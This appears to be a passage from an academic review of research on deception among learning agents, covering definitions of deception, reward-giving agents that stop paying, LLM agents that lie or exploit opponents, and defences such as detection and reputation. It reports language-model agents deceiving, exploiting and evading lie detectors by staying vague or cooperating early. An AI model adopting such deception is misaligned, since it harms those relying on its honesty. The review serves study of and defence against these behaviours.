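Now let φ be "the giver will reward cooperation this round", and suppose the giver has stopped giving rewards. The giver's intention is fairly easy to establish if giving rewards reduces its own reward, because it would not have rewarded cooperation that it was going to get anyway. The test is inconclusive in the LIO paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving rewards did not reduce the giver's own reward.

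The recipient's belief is harder to establish. It cooperates as though payment were coming, but this shows a belief only if it would have acted differently had it known otherwise. Ward and colleagues test this with a version of the game in which the target observes whether φ is true and chooses its policy accordingly. A recipient that could relearn in that version would cooperate only when payment was coming. It therefore has a false belief in the original game, and the giver may have deceived it. A recipient with a fixed policy would cooperate either way, so it has no belief about φ. A recipient that is permanently stuck in the habit loses the most, but it may be exploited without being deceived.

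The condition on the giver's own belief does little to distinguish a giver that planned from the start to stop paying from one that simply learns to pay less. In the war game, the sender counts as not believing that it is strong because it defends whether or not it is strong. By the same reasoning, a giver that lowers its payments a little at each update, without responding to whether it will pay later, doesn't believe φ either, so it also meets the condition.

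Payments also expose a gap in the definition, since its three conditions don't explicitly require the deceiver to cause the false belief. This hardly matters in the war game, where the sender can affect the target only through what the target sees. But a payment changes the recipient's reward directly. A giver could intend to bring about the recipient's decision by paying for it, while the recipient has a relevant false belief that came from elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts the definition to algorithms and closes this gap by requiring the algorithm to cause the target to accept the falsehood, but the adapted version no longer mentions intention.

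Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had earlier tried to identify deception without referring to explicit beliefs and intentions. They asked whether the sender would still have an incentive to influence the target if the target could observe the truth. If not, the sender's influence must come from signalling. They acknowledge that this test doesn't cleanly separate signalling from other influence when a sender can use both, as one that gives payments can.

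Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the behavioural definition into an automatic check in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They credit the definitions to the full paper that followed, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The check tests each condition of the definition in every possible setting of a game. During training, an agent starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with a better one that passes the check.

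They tested the check on the war game and on a game in which the target bets on a number that only the sender can see. The sender usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. The sender learned to deceive when there was no safeguard, but with the check it learned the best honest policy in both games. Another method, which removed the sender's influence on the target during training, also worked in the war game. In the betting game it left the sender with nothing to learn, because the sender could get reward only through the target's bet. That method would also defeat the purpose of incentives, which is to influence others. Both games last a single step and the target's policy never changes, so neither can represent a payment that stops after the recipient has learned to rely on it.

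### Measuring deception by the listener's losses

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, make deception a matter of degree and measure it from the listener's side. They compare how well the listener does after hearing the speaker with how well it would have done on its earlier beliefs:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_L(b_0)}\left[r_L(s,a_t)\right] - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_L(b_t)}\left[r_L(s,a_t)\right]$$

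Here $b_0$ is the listener's belief before the conversation, $b_t$ its belief at step t, $\pi_L$ its policy and $r_L$ its reward in state s of the world. Positive regret means the speaker was deceptive, and negative regret means it was altruistic. Their printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts their explanation. The reward can be what the listener earns or how accurate its beliefs are. The lie in the Stag Hunt is altruistic by the first measure and deceptive by the second.

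Fifty people rated the deceptiveness of exchanges about a house sale, nutrition advice and small talk, to test which measure best matches ordinary judgement. Damage to the listener's beliefs correlated with the ratings at 0.67, 0.25 and 0.37 respectively, and lost reward at 0.34, 0.17 and 0.26. A combination of the two did best, at 0.70, 0.37 and 0.48, though this is partly to be expected because the combination was fitted by regression. People's judgements depended more on what the listener came to believe than on the reward it lost, which is a reason to keep deception separate from exploitation.

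In this model the speaker only sends messages and can't change the listener's reward function, so the model needs to be extended to cover payments. Suppose the recipient in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have kept defecting if it had never dealt with the giver. Its regret in earnings is then calculated in the same way as its exploitation, so after 100 paid rounds the regret becomes positive only after more than 50 unpaid rounds. The result would be the same if the giver had announced when the last payment would be.

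*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) instead compares the victim's choices with those of an agent that can see through the deception. Such an agent would take the wage for 100 rounds and defect as soon as the payments stopped. By that standard, the recipient loses 1 point in the first unpaid round, even though it is still well ahead of where it would have been without the deal.

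## Evidence of deception among learning agents, and proposed defences

Chelărescu looks for signs of deception in five main papers. In two of them, on LIO and on gifting, agents can reward one another. In the other three, no agent can reshape another's reward function, so they don't fit his description of social learning. In one of these, by Hughes and colleagues, agents can fine one another, but the fines are part of the game's fixed rules. Chelărescu uses the other three papers to argue more broadly that agents that learn from one another are easy to deceive.

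### Influence, guilt and imitation

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. Agent k's reward becomes

$$r_k = \alpha e_k + \beta c_k$$

where $e_k$ is its environmental reward, $c_k$ is its influence, and α and β are weights. To measure influence, the agent compares the other agent's action probabilities, given what agent k actually did, with their average over everything agent k might have done instead. The bigger the difference, the bigger the bonus. The bonus goes to the influencer, and the other agent's reward function stays the same.

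Chelărescu says that Jaques and colleagues note an additional risk of deception, but their caveats are narrower. They warn that an agent might influence another "in a non-cooperative way", and that lying might benefit an agent in one-off encounters. They see no advantage in lying in repeated play, because listeners would learn to ignore the liar.

In one of their experiments, agents could send one another symbols. Speakers got a bonus for influencing listeners, but listeners learned to act from the game's rewards alone, so they were free to ignore the messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that others influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages were useful on the whole, but it doesn't rule out deception. A speaker that tells the truth nine times out of ten can raise a listener's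 total reward and still deceive it the tenth time. The correlation may also arise because better learners are better both at using messages and at collecting apples.

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a form of guilt (a penalty for earning more than others) and a form of envy (a penalty for earning less). They describe the guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when the population shared it. Chelărescu reports this correctly, but infers that an agent incapable of deception should be vulnerable to deception. The experiment doesn't support that inference, because every agent could see a smoothed record of everyone's rewards, so any exploitation was visible. A guilty agent loses because of what it values, even if it knows exactly what the others are doing.

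The third paper, by Ndousse and colleagues, concerns novices that learn by watching experts. The researchers built each novice's network to predict the next state of the game. Chelărescu mistakenly writes that the experts shape the novices' learning by changing what the novices try to predict.

In the main game, agents earned 1 point for each goal they visited in a hidden order and lost 1.5 points for each one they visited out of order. Successful novices waited while an expert incurred the penalties of working out the order, then followed the expert. If anything, the novices took advantage of the experts. As Chelărescu acknowledges, Ndousse and colleagues left the study of experts with different goals to future work. They also point out that a novice can learn to stop following an agent if following brings a low reward.

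Two details of the experiment suggest how such an expert might cause harm. One novice came to depend on the experts after about 500,000 episodes and did worse alone, until the researchers had it spend 75% of its training alone. The novices could also judge an expert's success by its colour, which the game shifted from red to blue as the expert collected rewards. The experts couldn't fake this signal, but if they could choose their own colour, a failing expert could pass for a successful one.

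Chelărescu also cites *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020), which shows that an outside attacker can cut a team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% by tampering with one agent's observations. This attack is a security failure rather than deception by another learner.

### Agents rewarded for deceiving

Aitchison and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. In their game, red players try to kill a general, blue players try to rescue him, and green players are neutral. Players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

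The deceiving agents get a bonus for actions that make their true role look less likely. Each agent estimates what observers believe about its role and uses Bayes' rule to work out how an action would change that belief. Suppose observers think a player is equally likely to be red or blue, and that red players take an action 10% of the time and blue players 40%. After seeing the action, observers should lower the probability of red from 50% to 20%, so a red player earns a bonus for taking it.

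Agents trained in this way deceived the other players, in the sense of causing false beliefs, and also performed better. But Aitchison and colleagues rewarded the deception directly, so its success doesn't show that agents would learn to deceive without such a bonus. The agents deceived through their visible behaviour, and players did not reward one another.

### Language models that exploit or mislead one another

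Recent experiments with language models have tested whether similar behaviour appears without a bonus for deception. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to play simple repeated games. An ordinary learner updated its policy after each 20-round episode to increase its score in a single episode. A "shaper" updated only after five episodes, to increase its total score over all five, and it was also given a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could lose points early and still raise its total by changing what its opponent learned.

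These were the average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies (zero-sum) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. For a while it cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated even less. The opponent ended with 0.10 points per round, although always defecting would have earned it at least 1. By the measure in Chelărescu's thesis, the shaper exploited it by 0.90 points per round. This is a clearer case than the earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues, which showed no exploitation by that measure. Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that giving an ordinary learner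 a summary of past play in the current episode did not turn it into a shaper.

The agents influenced each other only through their moves in the game, not through messages or payments, so an agent can exploit another without access to its reward function. It is less clear whether the shaper also deceived its opponent, because the experiment didn't test what the opponent expected. The same method helped both players in the Stag Hunt, where 90% of pairs of ordinary learners had settled on the worse outcome.

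Other experiments let agents make statements that researchers can compare with the facts. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announced what they would do next, including whom they would attack. They broke 44% of these declarations when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. The increase came mostly from agents more often naming one target and attacking another. An agent may change its plan after declaring it, so the 44% is best read as an upper limit on deliberate lies about the next move.

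Models also differ greatly in how readily they lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents that only stood to gain from deception with agents instructed to deceive. In the low-trust setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9.38% of cases without instructions and 87.50% with them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 53.12% and 85.94%. The instructed agents also received a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole increase.

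These results support Chelărescu's concern that agents may deceive one another for their own benefit. But these agents used language to deceive, whereas he feared that agents would do so by changing one another's rewards.

### Detecting a deceiver

Chelărescu suggests that one way to detect deception is to probe an agent repeatedly and classify it by how it behaves. This assumes that a transgressor always remains one. He calls the method highly unethical because the tester has to create tempting opportunities to deceive.

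That objection is reasonable for people, but much weaker for small learning programs, which developers routinely test in this way. The assumption that an agent's type is fixed is a bigger problem. A LIO agent that rewards others at first and stops later would pass an early test, as would the shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which began by cooperating. The tester also needs to know which situations lead an agent to deceive. Someone who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only with instructions to lie would learn that it can deceive, but not how rarely it does so without them.

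His less intrusive alternative is to judge an agent by talking to it through a "cheap" channel, where sending a message doesn't reduce an agent's reward or commit it to anything. This requires agents that can talk, which LIO agents can't, and whose messages reveal something about their intentions. Jaques and colleagues cite a 1982 theoretical result by Crawford and Sobel that such messages carry less information the more the interests of speaker and listener diverge, so this check is least informative about the agents that most need checking.

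Fluent language doesn't necessarily solve this. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents based on Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden "impostors" try to eliminate the other players, who can meet, talk and vote to eject a suspect. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and seldom told outright lies. Nearly everything either side said was a proposal or request, such as where to go next, though impostors offered slightly more explanations and denials. A lie detector that compared statements with facts would miss most of this evasion. The impostors deceived more under social pressure, but deception had no reliable link to winning.

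A better detector might measure how a conversation changes the listener's beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes "belief misalignment", a measure of how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it, averaged over the speaker's statements. This can catch a misleading answer that contains no false statement. But the evaluator has to know the truth and what the listener believes, which a suspicious agent in the middle of a game usually doesn't.

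### Punishing, avoiding or refusing a deceiver

Chelărescu looks to the work on guilt and envy for defences against deception. Guilt could discourage an agent from gaining by deception, but only if that agent has it, and a developer who wants an agent to exploit others has no reason to include it. He also proposes that agents punish those who gain an unfair advantage, but acknowledges that the punisher then has to work out whether the advantage came from deception.

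Hughes and colleagues tested a similar kind of punishment, though it targeted inequality rather than deception. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. In Harvest, where fines directly discourage picking too many apples, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the picking sustainable, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, because fining an agent for idleness doesn't show it that it should clean.

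Unequal rewards are also a poor sign of deception. In the two-player Escape Room, an open and fair payment of 2 points leaves the agent at the door with 8 points and the agent at the lever with 1. An envious agent would still object to the difference. Conversely, a deceiver that was far behind could cheat its way to an equal share without arousing envy.

Choosing partners avoids the cost of fines. Chelărescu cites Anastassacos and colleagues (2019), who found that partner selection affects whether agents end up cooperating. An agent needs to know how potential partners have behaved, and it needs an alternative partner, which the two-player LIO games don't offer. Chelărescu points out that a malevolent agent could cooperate to gain trust and do more damage later. Checking past behaviour is weak protection against this strategy, because the deceiver's record is good until it does the damage.

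Reputation has much the same weakness, but it could let an agent benefit from other agents' experience. Chelărescu proposes that recipients reject incentives from givers with a bad reputation. This would work only if agents can recognise one another and share reliable reports, and if a cheat can't return under a new name. In the Harvest experiments on gifting, agents couldn't tell one another apart. Refusal also comes too late if the harm begins when a giver stops giving rewards.

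Repeated contact may not be enough to deter deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* reports that giving agents in the sustainability game a memory of their neighbours left the overall rate of broken declarations largely unchanged. Jaques and colleagues expected liars to lose influence in repeated play, but that requires listeners to learn from being misled and to act on what they learn, and a memory provides only the information.

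Another option is to train agents against deceivers before they meet real ones. Chelărescu considers self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of itself. He concludes that self-play would prepare the agent for deception only if it could recreate that deception perfectly.

### Recipients that mislead the giver

All these defences protect recipients from dishonest givers, but a recipient can also mislead a giver by pretending that it needs a larger payment than it does. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem where the giver is a regulator that pays people to make sustainable choices, such as cycling. The regulator offers more to people who seem reluctant, so a keen cyclist could gain by posing as a committed driver.

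In earlier models, the person could report a false profile. Here the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so the cyclist has to travel often by car to maintain the pretence. The person benefits from this only if the larger incentives outweigh the disadvantage of making choices they don't like.

Araldo and colleagues prove a limit on the gain from larger incentives in round t:

$$\text{gain}_t \leq R\,\sqrt{\frac{(t-1)\,I}{2}}$$

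R is the difference in expected benefit to the impostor between the highest and lowest incentives. I measures how different the real and pretended profiles can look in a single choice. The regulator has seen t − 1 choices by round t, and each can add at most I to the evidence for the false profile. If the profiles are hard to tell apart, I is small and so is the possible gain. A regulator that is less able to tell people apart may therefore be harder to manipulate, but it will also target its incentives less accurately.

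If C is the smallest cost of pretending for one round, pretending can't pay as long as

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{I}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

For example, if C is a fifth of R and I is 0.02, the guarantee covers the first four rounds. After that, pretending may or may not be worthwhile.

Araldo and colleagues also ran simulations based on real travel choices in London. They identified three types of traveller in the data, who preferred cycling, public transport and driving. The best incentives to get them to cycle were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. Honest cyclists did better than impostors when the regulator learned from their choices, but impostors did better when it believed what they reported, because they could claim to be drivers and still cycle.

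The same problem could arise with LIO. In its fully decentralized version, a giver estimates the recipient's policy from its behaviour, so a recipient might receive larger rewards by acting reluctant. The over-rewarded cleaner in Chelărescu's thesis shows that a giver can lose heavily, though nothing indicates that the cleaner misrepresented itself. The protection that Araldo and colleagues found may also be weaker against learning agents. They assume that an impostor keeps one false profile, and they rule out long-term planning, arguing that people have limited time and computing power. A trained agent could learn to act reluctant just long enough to convince the giver.
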